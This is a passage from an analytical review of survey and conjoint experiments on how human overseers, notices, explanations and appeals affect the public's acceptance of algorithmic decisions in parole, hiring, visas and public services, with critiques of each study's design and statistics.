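Ratings in the regression were an estimated 11.08 points higher with an overseer than with a notice, and 34.10 points higher than with neither. These differences are about 6% and 17% of the slider's full range. A notice alone raised ratings by 23.02 points, so an agency could get about two-thirds of the larger gain without hiring an overseer.

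The overseer's advantage over a notice is almost the same size as the average drop in ratings from a 10-percentage-point rise in the error rate. But the drop depends on where the rise starts. Across all the vignettes about algorithms, the average rating fell by 17.82 points between error rates of 10% and 20%, and by 5.96 points between 40% and 50%. An overseer worth 11.08 points would offset less than two-thirds of the first drop, but would equal nearly twice the second. So when a system is fairly accurate, an overseer makes up for a smaller increase in errors than the average drop implies.

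Whether an average rating is above zero also means little, because ratings depend on how often the decisions are wrong. The decisions in the vignettes were wrong 30% of the time on average, which would be unacceptable in most parole systems. By Waldman and Martin's estimates, an algorithm with only a notice would score about 18 if it were wrong 10% of the time.

The overseer's effect varied between decisions. The importance scores in the table come from a separate survey of 400 people, and the last column is the overseer's gain divided by the loss from errors.

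| Decision | Importance score | Overseer's gain over a notice | Loss per 10-point rise in errors | Rise in errors that the gain offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potholes | −8.0 | 2.34 (not significant) | 12.07 | 2 points |
| School funding | 42.3 | 8.68 | 10.14 | 9 points |
| Police patrols | 42.4 | 16.77 | 10.53 | 16 points |
| Health services | 66.9 | 12.72 | 10.26 | 12 points |
| Parole | 66.2 | 18.98 | 11.06 | 17 points |

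An overseer raised ratings significantly more for police patrols, health services and parole than for potholes, although Waldman and Martin had expected an overseer to help less as decisions became more important. Importance does not fully explain the pattern, because school funding and police patrols had nearly the same importance score, but the overseer added about twice as much for police patrols. The two largest gains were for decisions in which the state can use force against someone. The study covered only five decisions, so this may be a coincidence.

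Errors lowered ratings by about the same amount for every decision, whether the agency fixed the wrong potholes or kept the wrong people in prison. Participants may have reacted to the percentage without thinking much about what it meant, which would be understandable at 20 seconds per vignette. If so, the 17-point figure for parole is a poor guide to how many wrongly held prisoners people would tolerate in exchange for an overseer.

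The algorithm with an overseer also scored 17.66 points above the human decision-makers. Much of this gap comes from the particular vignettes that went into the averages, so it may not mean that people prefer a supervised machine to officials. In half of the vignettes, the decision-maker relied on people's online browsing, which lowered ratings by 22.76 points for humans but only 8.33 for algorithms. Each 10-point rise in errors also lowered ratings more for humans (14.84 points, compared with 10.80).

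Researchers can use these estimates to predict ratings for a more ordinary case, with data gathered for the purpose and an error rate of 10%, which is two steps below the average:

humans: −8.72 + (22.76 ÷ 2) + (2 × 14.84) ≈ 32

algorithm with an overseer: 8.94 + (8.33 ÷ 2) + (2 × 10.80) ≈ 35

The gap shrinks from about 18 points to about 2. This calculation assumes that each step in the error rate lowers ratings by the same amount, and that data and errors affect ratings equally with and without an overseer. But it shows how much the ranking of humans and overseen algorithms can depend on which levels researchers include.

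### What the sentence about the overseer leaves open

Participants read nothing about the overseer except that the organisation "hires a privacy professional to oversee the decision". (An example in the paper's main text leaves out the word "privacy".) They did not learn whether this person looks at each case or can change anything. Waldman and Martin call the arrangement human-in-the-loop governance, but the sentence could equally describe someone who monitors the program from a distance. A privacy specialist is also an odd choice for checking whether the right prisoners get parole, and some participants may have taken the sentence as a promise to protect personal data.

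The version with neither safeguard ends by stating that the organisation "does not notify citizens or provide oversight over the decision". Few agencies would write this about themselves, and it reads like an admission of negligence. The 34-point difference therefore combines the benefit of having an overseer with the damage done by the admission. A vignette with no statement about governance would help to separate the two effects.

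The comparison with a notice is better, because both versions describe an organisation that does something responsible. But the vignettes with an overseer never mention a notice, so the 11.08 points are the difference between two safeguards. An agency that already tells citizens about its program can't assume that adding an overseer would raise its ratings by the same amount.

Participants could also interpret the error rate in different ways. In every vignette, they read that "upon review" a certain share of the decisions were incorrect, and only then read about the overseer. Some may have thought the mistakes happened despite the overseer, and others that the organisation hired the overseer to deal with them. If participants expected the overseer to cut the error rate by about 10 percentage points, that expectation alone could explain the overseer's whole gain over a notice.

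This ambiguity makes it hard to use the results to test the instrumental account, which predicts a larger benefit from an overseer at higher error rates. Waldman and Martin conclude that oversight raises legitimacy even when a system makes many errors, but their reported regression estimates a single overseer effect for all error rates. They could test the instrumental prediction with their existing data by letting that effect vary with the error rate.

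Repetition may have made the overseer more prominent than it would be in real life. Each participant saw each of the three governance sentences about ten times, always at the end of the vignette. By the twentieth vignette, many participants would have noticed which sentences kept changing. Waldman and Martin argue that weighing several factors at once makes it harder to give answers that merely look good, but this is more plausible for the first few vignettes than for later ones. In the lending experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, each person read a single story, and supervision made no difference.

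Researchers can check for this by analysing only the first vignette that each person rated. Repeated ratings make an experiment much cheaper, but using only the first ones would leave about 98 people for each type of governance. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 50 points, this sample would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an 11-point effect, although it would almost certainly detect a 34-point one.

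The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of those who rated algorithms, 42% were aged 25 to 34 and only 3% were 65 or older. Waldman and Martin say they wanted to test relationships between concepts and did not design the sample to represent the country. This is a reasonable defence of the finding that an overseer raises legitimacy ratings. It is less convincing for the finding that an overseer raises them about as much as cutting the error rate by 10 percentage points, because that figure depends on how much these participants care about oversight and errors.

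### Final decisions by humans in Germany and Finland

Kern and colleagues had a much better sample because they added their vignettes to the July 2021 wave of the German Internet Panel, which recruits people at random from the population and lends equipment to those who are not online. Their analysis of fairness used 15,525 ratings by 3,930 people.

Their vignettes covered banking, employment, early release from prison and support for unemployed people. In each setting, they varied who made the decision and whether it also used data from the internet. In every setting except prison, they also varied whether the decision could help or harm the person, for example by granting support or cutting benefits. Each respondent rated one vignette from each setting, so nobody saw two versions of the same case, which makes repetition less of a concern.

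The vignettes also described the human's role more precisely. In one version of the unemployment story, a computer program compares a job seeker with people a support measure has helped and automatically decides whether she gets the measure. In another, the program only makes a recommendation, and an employee makes the final decision. In the third, the employee makes the comparison and decides, using information from the program. Even the "human" version therefore involves a computer, and people might have rated a vignette about an official with a paper file differently.

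On average, respondents rated an employee who decides with a recommendation about as fair as an employee who decides without one. They rated the program alone as less fair than either. Acceptability ratings followed nearly the same pattern. The fairness and acceptability ratings were so closely related (a rank correlation of 0.907) that respondents may not have distinguished between the two.

As in the American experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, the average combines settings with different results. In banking, people rated the recommendation version as fairer than the mainly human one. In the other three settings, they valued the human's part in the decision more. They objected most to full automation in employment and prison decisions.

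The effect of who decides also varied from person to person, judging by the better fit of a model that allowed for this. A sample with a different mix of people could therefore produce a different average effect, which is another reason to doubt that results from Mechanical Turk generalise.

*The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* sorted the reasons people gave in 3,697 written explanations, from the same wave of the panel, into four themes: the human element in decision-making, shortcomings in the data, the social impact of AI and the properties of AI itself. An overseer may not address all of these. For example, someone who objects to a bank searching the internet for information about her may object just as much if an employee reads the results.

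German respondents judged a human who had the final say, which is a stronger role than that of someone hired to "oversee" a program. The human also had the final say in two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026). They found that having a human review an algorithm's recommendation eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human gave it minimal scrutiny.

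*Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports randomised survey experiments on child protection decisions, run by researchers in Finland with 842 senior public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. The experiments varied whether a human had discretion over the decision and whether the use of the algorithm was transparent. Human discretion and transparency each raised perceived legitimacy in both samples, so the benefit of discretion is not limited to Americans on Mechanical Turk.

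Both features had larger effects on administrators than on citizens, contrary to what the researchers had expected. *AI in the Public Eye*, a conference paper about the citizens' experiment, predicted that citizens would be more reluctant than civil servants to leave decisions to an algorithm and would care more about disclosure. Administrators may have responded more strongly to human discretion because they know what it involves, or because it protects the role of people like them. Either way, a ministry that tested a new system only on its own officials would probably overestimate how much human discretion would reassure the public.

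### Giving reasons without adding a human

People may want a human involved partly because they expect a human to explain the decision. An organisation could provide that explanation and keep the decision automated. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested how well an explanation can substitute for human involvement. They surveyed 4,250 people in Germany, using quotas to match the population by age, gender and education.

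Every participant read three official letters, each rejecting a request. An asylum seeker wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother wanted a place in a bilingual daycare centre, and a student wanted to enter a psychology master's programme. In the human version, an official called Meyer signed the letter. The automated version stated that the decision was made "completely automatically and without human involvement".

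The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of explanation. In the daycare story, the first letter gave no reasons, and the second said only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations. The third explained the general rule that places depend on the capacity of the centres a parent selects. The last two added details about the mother's own case, one saying that the centres she had chosen were full and the other that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

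Participants rated how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, both from 1 to 7. Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The table gives their regression estimates, in points on this scale.

| Explanation in the letter | Gain over no reasons, human decision | Gain over no reasons, automated decision | Remaining advantage of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
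| No reasons | – | – | 0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Rule and why this applicant failed | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.19 |
| Rule and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

Explaining why the applicant failed raised the rating of an automated decision by 1.22 points, about twice the 0.58-point advantage that human decisions had when neither kind came with reasons. An automated decision with this explanation therefore scored about 0.64 points higher than a human decision without one. A public authority that can provide only one of individual reasons and an official's signature would probably do better with the reasons.

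With individual reasons, the advantage of a human was still about a third of its original size. Henning and Langenbach conclude that such reasons effectively closed the gap in the asylum and university stories, where the remaining differences were not statistically significant. This is convincing for the university story, where the differences were only 0.06 and 0.08 points. In the asylum story they were 0.18 and 0.22 points, close to the overall averages. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.4 for the 0.18-point difference, so a considerable gap may remain.

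This vignette is even less clear than the American ones about what the human did. Participants cannot tell from Meyer's signature whether he studied the file or just signed a stack of letters, while the automated version states explicitly that no human was involved. The initial gap of 0.58 might have been smaller if the automated letter had just been unsigned, or larger if Meyer had described how he reached his decision.

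The content of the reasons also affected ratings. In the daycare story, participants gave higher ratings when the letter said that the chosen centres were full than when it said that a wider search could have produced an offer. The second letter may have seemed to blame the mother for being too choosy. The reference to "applicable regulations" raised ratings overall, even though it gave applicants no information about their case. An authority could therefore improve its ratings by adding a sentence that doesn't help anyone understand or challenge a decision. However, a favourable rating from an observer doesn't mean that a real applicant would drop her complaint.

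None of the letters offered human review, so the experiment can't show whether giving reasons would make a reviewer unnecessary. Reasons could even make a reviewer more useful, because an applicant who knows she was rejected for lacking two course credits can tell the reviewer exactly what to check.

The results may also depend on how simple the decisions were. The student had 8 credits in biological psychology and needed 10, so it took little judgement to see that she fell short. A good explanation may have persuaded participants that a machine was capable of making that decision. Parole boards, by contrast, have to predict how a prisoner will behave after release, and the prisoner may find more to dispute in the reasons for that prediction.

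## Conjoint experiments: oversight weighed against accuracy and appeal

In a vignette experiment, people can rate every safeguard highly without giving anything up. Employers often have to choose, for example between paying for more accurate software and paying for recruiters who decide whether to follow the software's suggestions, so they need to know which matters more to applicants. Conjoint experiments are better suited to this question because respondents compare systems, and the one with more human involvement may also make more mistakes.

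### A paired choice

Marketing researchers have used conjoint experiments since the 1970s to study what consumers want from a product. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto worked out how political scientists could use them to estimate causal effects. They objected that ordinary survey experiments often change several things at once. Pan and colleagues did this when they compared an expert panel with a single contractor. Conjoint experiments avoid the problem by randomising every attribute separately.

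The six attributes in the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues could combine into 144 systems. The table shows a paraphrase of one of the pairs participants saw.

| Feature | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI alone | A human, using the AI's suggestions |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | About 10% | About 30% |
| Explanation of the decision | None | A meaningful one |
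| Opt-out to a human evaluation | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal to a human | Yes | Yes |
| Bias audit by an independent body | No | No |

Participants had to pick the system they would prefer to be evaluated by and could not reject both. They then rated how acceptable each one was on a five-point scale. Someone who picks System B accepts three times as many wrongful rejections, but researchers cannot tell from that choice whether she did so for the human or for the explanation. To separate the two, they need many choices in which each feature appears alongside every mix of the others. The 1,919 job seekers made 15,352 choices in total.

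### The average marginal component effect

The AMCE measures how a system's chances change when one attribute changes and everything else stays the same. In a simplified form of the definition given by Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, the AMCE of level a compared with level b is:

AMCE = average over R of [P(a, R) − P(b, R)]

P is the probability that people choose the system. R stands for everything else on the screen, here the system's other five attributes and all six of its rival's.

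Researchers can't observe these differences directly, because participants do not judge every pair twice with one attribute changed. But a computer drew the attributes independently, so systems with level a had about the same mix of other features, and of rivals, as systems with level b. The AMCE is therefore the difference between two shares:

AMCE = share of systems with level a that people chose − share of systems with level b that people chose

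Participants chose 60.4% of the systems in which a human decided with suggestions from an AI and 32.0% of those in which the AI decided alone. The difference is 28.4 percentage points. The published figure, 28.7, comes from a regression that adjusts for chance differences in the systems' other features.

Conjoint experiments work only if people's choices are not affected by earlier pairs or by which system appears on the left. When Wang and colleagues controlled for the order of the pairs and the position of each system, no average marginal component effect (AMCE) changed by as much as 0.1 points.

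An AMCE can look smaller than the preference behind it because it includes pairs in which both systems offer an appeal, or neither does, and participants can't use the appeal to choose between them. When only one system offers an appeal, the share of participants' choices going to that system is 50% plus the AMCE. The appeal's AMCE was 15.6 points, so participants chose the system with an appeal in about 66% of these pairs. When a human took part in one system and AI decided alone in the other, they chose the system with a human about 77% of the time.

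An option that wins 77% of choices is not necessarily preferred by 77% of people. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) showed that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference. Suppose that 40 out of 100 job seekers insist on a human and always choose a system with one over a system without. The other 60 would slightly rather have AI decide alone, but they care more about other features, so they still choose the human in 45% of such pairs. Together they choose the human 40 + (60 × 0.45) = 67% of the time. The AMCE is +17 points even though most people would prefer no human.

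In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 77% of participants chose systems with a human more often than systems without one. A majority probably does lean that way, but eight choices per person reveal little about any individual. When the researchers simulated participants who all had the same preference, the results varied between people almost as much as in the real data (a standard deviation of 0.27, compared with 0.30).

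AMCEs are also a poor guide to how many extra errors people would accept in exchange for human oversight. Adding a human raised a system's chances of being chosen by 27.2 points on average, and each percentage point off the error rate raised them by about 1.4. Dividing the first number by the second would imply that people would accept an error rate 19 points higher if a human were involved. An employer with a recruiter in charge could then wrongly reject 29% of qualified applicants instead of 10% without anyone objecting.

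Wang and colleagues warn against reading their estimates as exchange rates between accuracy and human involvement. If half of the applicants chose almost entirely by accuracy and the other half almost entirely by whether a human was involved, the two averages would match, but the extra rejections would infuriate the first half and hardly bother the second. The estimates also come from error rates between 10% and 30%, and there is no reason to expect them to hold between 40% and 60%.

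The estimates are more useful for predicting choices between systems like those in the experiment. If the effects simply add up, System B in the example gains 28.7 points from the human and 12.8 from the explanation, and loses 28.5 from its extra errors, so about 63% of participants would choose it.

### What the job seekers chose

Wang and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, and about three-quarters said AI had evaluated them before. The table shows how much each change raised the probability that participants chose a system.

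| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| From AI alone to a human deciding on AI suggestions | 28.7 |
| From AI alone to a human deciding after AI screening | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Appeal to a human after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Opt-out (a human evaluation from the start) | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the human and the safeguards extend at most 1.4 points either side, so the broad ranking is secure. The acceptability ratings gave a similar ranking. Excluding participants who rushed, gave every system the same rating or failed the manipulation check made almost no difference.

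The second row is the most surprising, because a recruiter who decides only after AI screening can't reverse the software's rejections, yet this arrangement gained nearly as much as one in which a recruiter decides every case. In an unplanned analysis, the small gap between the two stayed about the same when errors were more common. Participants may have valued a human decision for reasons other than the chance to reverse a rejection, or they may not have thought through what screening would mean for them. Judging by the pay, the average participant finished the whole survey in about five minutes.

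Human involvement mattered far more here than in the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, where supervision made no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because their participants had to choose between systems and were told who would decide rather than who would supervise.

### Whether errors make an appeal more valuable

The experiment's main purpose was to test the instrumental account, which predicts that applicants value an appeal more as wrongful rejections become more common. A study that finds no significant increase may have been too small to detect one. To address this, researchers can use an equivalence test, in which they first decide how large a change would have to be to matter, then check whether the data rule out changes that large in either direction.

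Wang and colleagues set the limit at 5 percentage points before they examined the data. They tested whether the change was greater than −5 and whether it was less than +5, each at the 5% significance level. Passing both tests is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between −5 and +5. (The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% at one end.)

| Feature | Effect at 10% errors | Change from 10% to 30% errors | 90% confidence interval | Within ±5? |
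|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 15.0 | +0.1 | −2.0 to 2.2 | Yes |
| Opt-out | 12.2 | +0.5 | −1.6 to 2.6 | Yes |
| Bias audit | 6.6 | +1.2 | −0.9 to 3.2 | Yes |
| Human involvement | 28.5 | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 | No |

The result for appeal is strong because even the top of its interval, 2.2 points, would be an increase of only about 15% in its effect while the number of wrongful rejections tripled. Appeal and the opt-out also pass a stricter test with a limit of 3 points.

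The result for the bias audit is weaker than the "yes" suggests. The audit's effect could increase by 3.2 points, or about half, and still be within the 5-point limit. A single limit for every feature is simple to preregister, but 5 points is a third of the appeal's effect and three-quarters of the audit's. An audit is also a poor test of the theory because auditors look for errors that fall unequally on different groups rather than a high overall error rate.

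The effect of human involvement changed in the opposite direction from the instrumental prediction. Human involvement added 28.5 points when 10% of qualified applicants lost out, 28.9 points at 20%, and 23.9 points at 30%.

But this drop depends on the statistical model. The main analysis used a linear model, which measures effects in percentage points. The drop was not significant (p = 0.21) in a logit model, which measures effects by how much they multiply the odds (the chance that people choose a system divided by the chance that they don't).

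The published averages show why the models disagree. With 10% errors, participants chose about 45% of systems in which AI decided alone and 74% of those with a human. With 30% errors, they chose about 20% and 44%. The gap shrinks from 29 points to 24, but including a human multiplies the odds of a system being chosen by a similar amount, about 3.4 in the first case and 3.1 in the second. Participants chose systems with many errors less often whoever decided, and the same multiplication of the odds adds fewer points when the starting percentage is low. Wang and colleagues therefore do not claim that humans lose value as errors increase. The instrumental account requires that humans gain value, and neither model gives any sign of this.

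### Which explanations survive

These results count against the simplest instrumental account, in which applicants believe the stated error rate, expect an appeal to fix a constant share of the mistakes, and value the appeal by how many mistakes it would fix. They fit the relational account, in which an appeal shows that the employer takes applicants seriously, however accurate the software is. But the experiment did not measure respect, and several other explanations also predict that applicants would value an appeal about equally at different error rates.

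Applicants may doubt that appeals work, especially at a company whose software keeps making mistakes. The screen said only that re-review was "available", so they had to guess how often it succeeded. Doubt alone would produce a flat result only if it exactly offset the increase in mistakes. If applicants expect an appeal to reverse half of the mistakes when there are 10 per 100 qualified applicants, they expect it to save five people. To expect the same five to be saved at higher error rates, they would have to think it reverses a quarter of 20 mistakes and a sixth of 30. This is possible, but it would be quite a coincidence if it happened for both appeal and the opt-out.

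The error rate was also ambiguous, as it was in the experiment by Waldman and Martin. If 30% is the share of qualified people who lose out after all appeals, an appeal has no mistakes left to correct, so people have no reason to value it more when the error rate is higher. Wang and colleagues mention a related possibility, that applicants took the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate implied.

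Participants may instead have weighed each row of the table separately and added up the results, in which case they would value an appeal equally at every error rate. The opt-out provides some evidence for this. It offers an evaluation by a human, so it should be worth less when a human already makes the decision. Its effect was the same either way, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −2.1 to 2.1 points. Many participants may simply have preferred "available" to "not available", although an applicant might still want an evaluation by a human who has not seen the AI's suggestion.

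Hainmueller and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate an AMCE without knowing how participants reach their decisions. This is a strength when the aim is to learn what people choose, but it means the estimates can't establish why.

An average can also hide opposite reactions. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) describes an immigration study whose average estimates suggested that an immigrant's country of origin made little difference, although it may have mattered to highly ethnocentric participants. Similarly, some job seekers may value an appeal more as errors rise while others give up on it, and an equivalence test on the average would not detect either group.

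To test whether applicants doubt that appeals work, researchers could show them how many wrongful rejections an appeal reverses. Including a system that makes no mistakes would also help, because even at the experiment's lowest error rate, one in ten qualified applicants was rejected, which gave applicants who cared only about the outcome a good reason to want an appeal.

### Preferring a system and thinking it legitimate

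Job seekers can prefer one hiring system to another and still think both are illegitimate. Wang and colleagues therefore asked separately whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to decide this way. This question comes closer to measuring legitimacy than questions about fairness or trust do. The average answer was 2.85 on a five-point scale, slightly below the midpoint.

Participants' intention to apply to employers that use AI hiring averaged 3.24. People who thought AI hiring more legitimate were usually more willing to apply (correlation 0.65). Still, 7.8% of participants, or about 150 people, doubted its legitimacy and intended to apply anyway. Some may have needed a job and felt they had no choice. The gap between average legitimacy and average intention to apply is harder to interpret, because the same score may not mean the same thing on a question about rights as on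 one about plans.

The 28.7 points measure which system people would rather face. The experiment does not estimate how much a human decision-maker adds to legitimacy, because it asked participants about the legitimacy of AI hiring in general, not of each system.

Wang and colleagues checked whether participants who more often chose systems with a human also gave different answers about legitimacy. The correlation was at most 0.14 in either direction, but the measure of each person's preference was very noisy, so the two attitudes could be more closely related than this figure suggests. If the simulation described earlier is roughly right, the measure's reliability was only about 0.19. Correcting for that would allow a true correlation of up to 0.14 ÷ √0.19, or about 0.32. Researchers could get a better answer by repeating the legitimacy question after each pair, though this would make the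 survey longer.

### Visas and parking permits in the United Kingdom

Human involvement mattered much less in an earlier British experiment. For *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023), Horvath, James and colleagues surveyed 2,143 people in December 2019. Participants saw five pairs of systems for processing work visas, then five pairs for processing residential parking permits, and chose one system from each pair. Half the participants, selected at random, were told that parking permits depended on where people lived, which left officials little discretion. The others were told that permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot of discretion.

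The table shows some of the estimated effects, in percentage points.

| Change | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of the decision from none to 25% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Human share from none to 50% | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Human share from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Appeal no longer possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
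| Cost per application from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |

Participants seemed to want as much human involvement as possible for visas and for parking permits with little discretion. Horvath and colleagues conclude that people preferred to cap human involvement at 25% where officials had a lot of discretion. People may reasonably worry that such officials will favour some neighbours over others.

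The evidence for a cap is weak, though. It depends on a single estimate of +4 points, which Horvath and colleagues report as significant only at the 10% level. (Their standard error of about 1 point would imply stronger significance, so either that figure or the reported level may be wrong.) Participants also rated each system's fairness, and those ratings did not peak at 25%. The estimated effects for the three human shares were 0, 1 and 2 points, none of them significant.

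The description of human involvement was also hard to picture. Participants read, for example, that an official processes the application "with 75% of the decision made by the computer algorithm". It is not clear what the official does with the other 25%, or which decision stands if the two disagree. Even at the lowest level of human involvement, where the algorithm made the whole decision, an official still processed the application. The hiring experiment's "AI decides alone" is a much starker alternative, which may be one reason why adding a human had a larger effect there.

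Horvath and colleagues had also expected human involvement to make up for a system's faults, such as inaccuracy or the lack of an appeal. They tested 66 combinations of a level of human involvement and another feature. Only one was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. In that case, people minded a £100 parking permit less when a human made most of the decision.

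For visas, the advantage of a 99% accurate algorithm was 2 points smaller when the human share was 75% than when it was zero, with a standard error of 2 points. This estimate is compatible with no change but also with a drop of about 5 points, so it does not prove that humans fail to compensate for inaccuracy. Wang and colleagues could rule out changes of that size for appeals because their estimates were more precise.

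### Judges, bank managers and algorithms

In a larger American study, *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) surveyed 9,030 adults in 2022, using quotas to match the population. Each participant was an observer, judging how others should make decisions about either pretrial release (whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail) or bank loans. Participants chose one decision-maker from each of ten pairs. Some saw only humans, some saw only algorithms, and the rest always chose between a human and an algorithm.

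Participants saw three performance figures for each decision-maker. For pretrial release, these were the crime rate among people it had mistakenly released and the shares of low-risk white and low-risk minority defendants it had mistakenly jailed. Each figure varied at random between 10% and 50%. A participant could, for example, see a judge with a high crime rate among those mistakenly released next to an algorithm that had mistakenly jailed many low-risk defendants.

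When choosing between a human and an algorithm, participants chose the human 7.6 percentage points more often for pretrial release and 4.3 points more often for loans, although the two performed equally well on average. Every pair contained one human and one algorithm, so a gap of 7.6 points means that participants chose the human 53.8% of the time and the algorithm 46.2%. These gaps are not directly comparable to the 27.2 points in the hiring experiment, where the equivalent split was about 77% to 23%, a gap of about 54 points.

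Better performance could easily outweigh this preference. Each extra percentage point on the crime rate lowered a decision-maker's chances of being chosen by 1.1 points. Bansak and Paulson calculate that an algorithm with a crime rate 8 points lower than an otherwise identical judge's would win a majority. A smaller advantage may be enough, because each choice the algorithm gains is one the judge loses. Every point off the algorithm's crime rate should therefore close the gap by about 2 points, and a difference of about 4 points would make the two equally popular.

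Poor performance counted almost equally against a human and an algorithm when participants compared the two directly. When participants saw only one type of decision-maker, errors counted slightly less against algorithms than against humans. Waldman and Martin similarly found that errors counted more against humans in ratings of public decisions.

Participants slightly preferred humans on average, but they were divided. In the pretrial release version, about 40% said that real-world human judges are both fairer than algorithms and better at keeping crime low. These participants chose the human 63% of the time. Another third said algorithms are better on both counts, and chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Some of the preference for humans may therefore come from participants who did not fully believe the figures they were shown and relied on their existing views of judges and algorithms.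 But Bansak and Paulson measured these beliefs after the choices, so some participants may have adjusted their beliefs to match their choices.

The study also suggests that asking people directly what they value can be misleading. In the pretrial release version, 26% of participants said their top priority was equal error rates for white and minority defendants, and 20% said it was a low rate of wrongful jailing. Yet equality had the smallest effect of all on their choices. Closing a 20-point gap between the two groups mattered about as much to them as cutting wrongful jailing by 3 points for both. Participants may have overstated their concern for equality, or they may not have subtracted one group's figure from the other's, since the screen did not show the gap. People who tell a pollster that they want human review might likewise give it less weight when something else is at stake.

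None of the decision-makers in the study combined a human with an algorithm, so it measures how much people prefer a judge to a machine but not how they view a judge who oversees one.

### Why the weight of a human varies

The next table shows the main estimates on a similar scale. Bansak and Paulson's figure for human involvement is half the gap they report, for the reason given above.

| Study | Human involvement | About 20 points fewer errors | Appeal |
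|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, hiring | 28.7 | 28.5 | 15.6 |
| Horvath and colleagues, visas | 4 | 18 | 9 |
| Bansak and Paulson, pretrial release | 3.8 | 22 | Not tested |

Participants gave accuracy a fairly similar weight in all three experiments, but the weight they gave human oversight varied about sevenfold. Human oversight mattered nearly twice as much as the right to appeal in the hiring experiment, but only about half as much in the visa experiment. A government department that relied only on the hiring results from American job seekers might spend money on officials when people would rather have the right to appeal.

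People may care more about having a human when they imagine being judged themselves, but the evidence is mixed. Job seekers chose how an employer would evaluate them, whereas British citizens do not need a visa to work in Britain and few of the Americans would have expected to face a bail hearing. In the parking experiment, however, people could well imagine needing a permit, and the human still added no more than 4 points.

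The wording is at least as plausible an explanation. "Human decides" is clear, but it is hard to tell what a 75% share of a decision means. The date may also matter, since the British survey took place before most people had used a chatbot. Researchers could test the first two explanations together by showing the hiring screen to both job seekers and observers, and randomly varying whether the human is described as making the decision or as responsible for a percentage of it.

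## From survey answers to behaviour and real systems

Job seekers in a conjoint experiment give up nothing by choosing a system with a human in charge. Someone who has actually been rejected by an employer has to decide whether to let the matter drop, spend an evening writing an appeal or warn friends away from the company. Researchers can study what human oversight changes outside a survey by observing behaviour directly or by checking how well survey answers match it.

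### Why behaviour is ambiguous

Tyler's theory predicts that people who think an authority is legitimate will defer to it even when they dislike its decision. Researchers could look for this deference in several kinds of behaviour, but each has other possible explanations.

| Behaviour | How it could reflect perceived legitimacy | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a decision quietly | She thinks the authority was entitled to decide | She does not know how to object |
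| Complying with an order | She feels she ought to obey | She fears a penalty or has no choice |
| Appealing | She thinks the decision was improper | She trusts the reviewer to put it right |
| Resisting, for example by criticising or gaming the system | She rejects the system's authority | She is under stress or wants a better result |
| Leaving, or refusing to apply | She does not want such a system to judge her | She has a better offer |

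The less choice people have, the less their compliance shows about whether they see a system as legitimate. Lack of choice may be why some job seekers who doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring still intended to apply.

Appeals are even harder to interpret, because a legitimate system may attract more of them. Suppose two agencies each reject 1,000 claims. At the first, 400 claimants think the decision was improper, but only 10% of them appeal, because they expect nobody to read the letter. At the second, only 200 think so, but 40% of them appeal, because they expect a fair hearing. The second agency gets 80 appeals and the first gets 40, although the second has half as many claimants who object. So if appeals rise after an agency hires a reviewer, that doesn't show that the reviewer has made things worse.

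Behaviour is more informative when people have a real alternative and know about it. Researchers could pay participants for a task, have software decide who gets a bonus, and let anyone it turns down pay a small sum for a second decision. They would also have to tell participants how often the second decision differs from the first. Otherwise, they could not tell whether someone paid because she objected to how the software decided or just because she thought she had a good chance of getting the bonus.

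### Choosing an algorithm and adjusting its advice

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, studied a choice between a human and an algorithm with money at stake. They recruited 292 people in Switzerland, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. Participants predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. Each participant made 20 predictions, and an accurate one could earn them up to 15 Swiss francs.

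Before each block of five predictions, participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. They also selected estimates that differed by no more than 2 percentiles between the two sources for any student, so better advice could not explain a preference for one source.

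The researchers assigned 108 participants to full delegation, in which the estimate they received automatically became their answer. The other 184 could change the estimate first. Participants under full delegation chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and those who could adjust the estimates chose it 7 percentage points more often.

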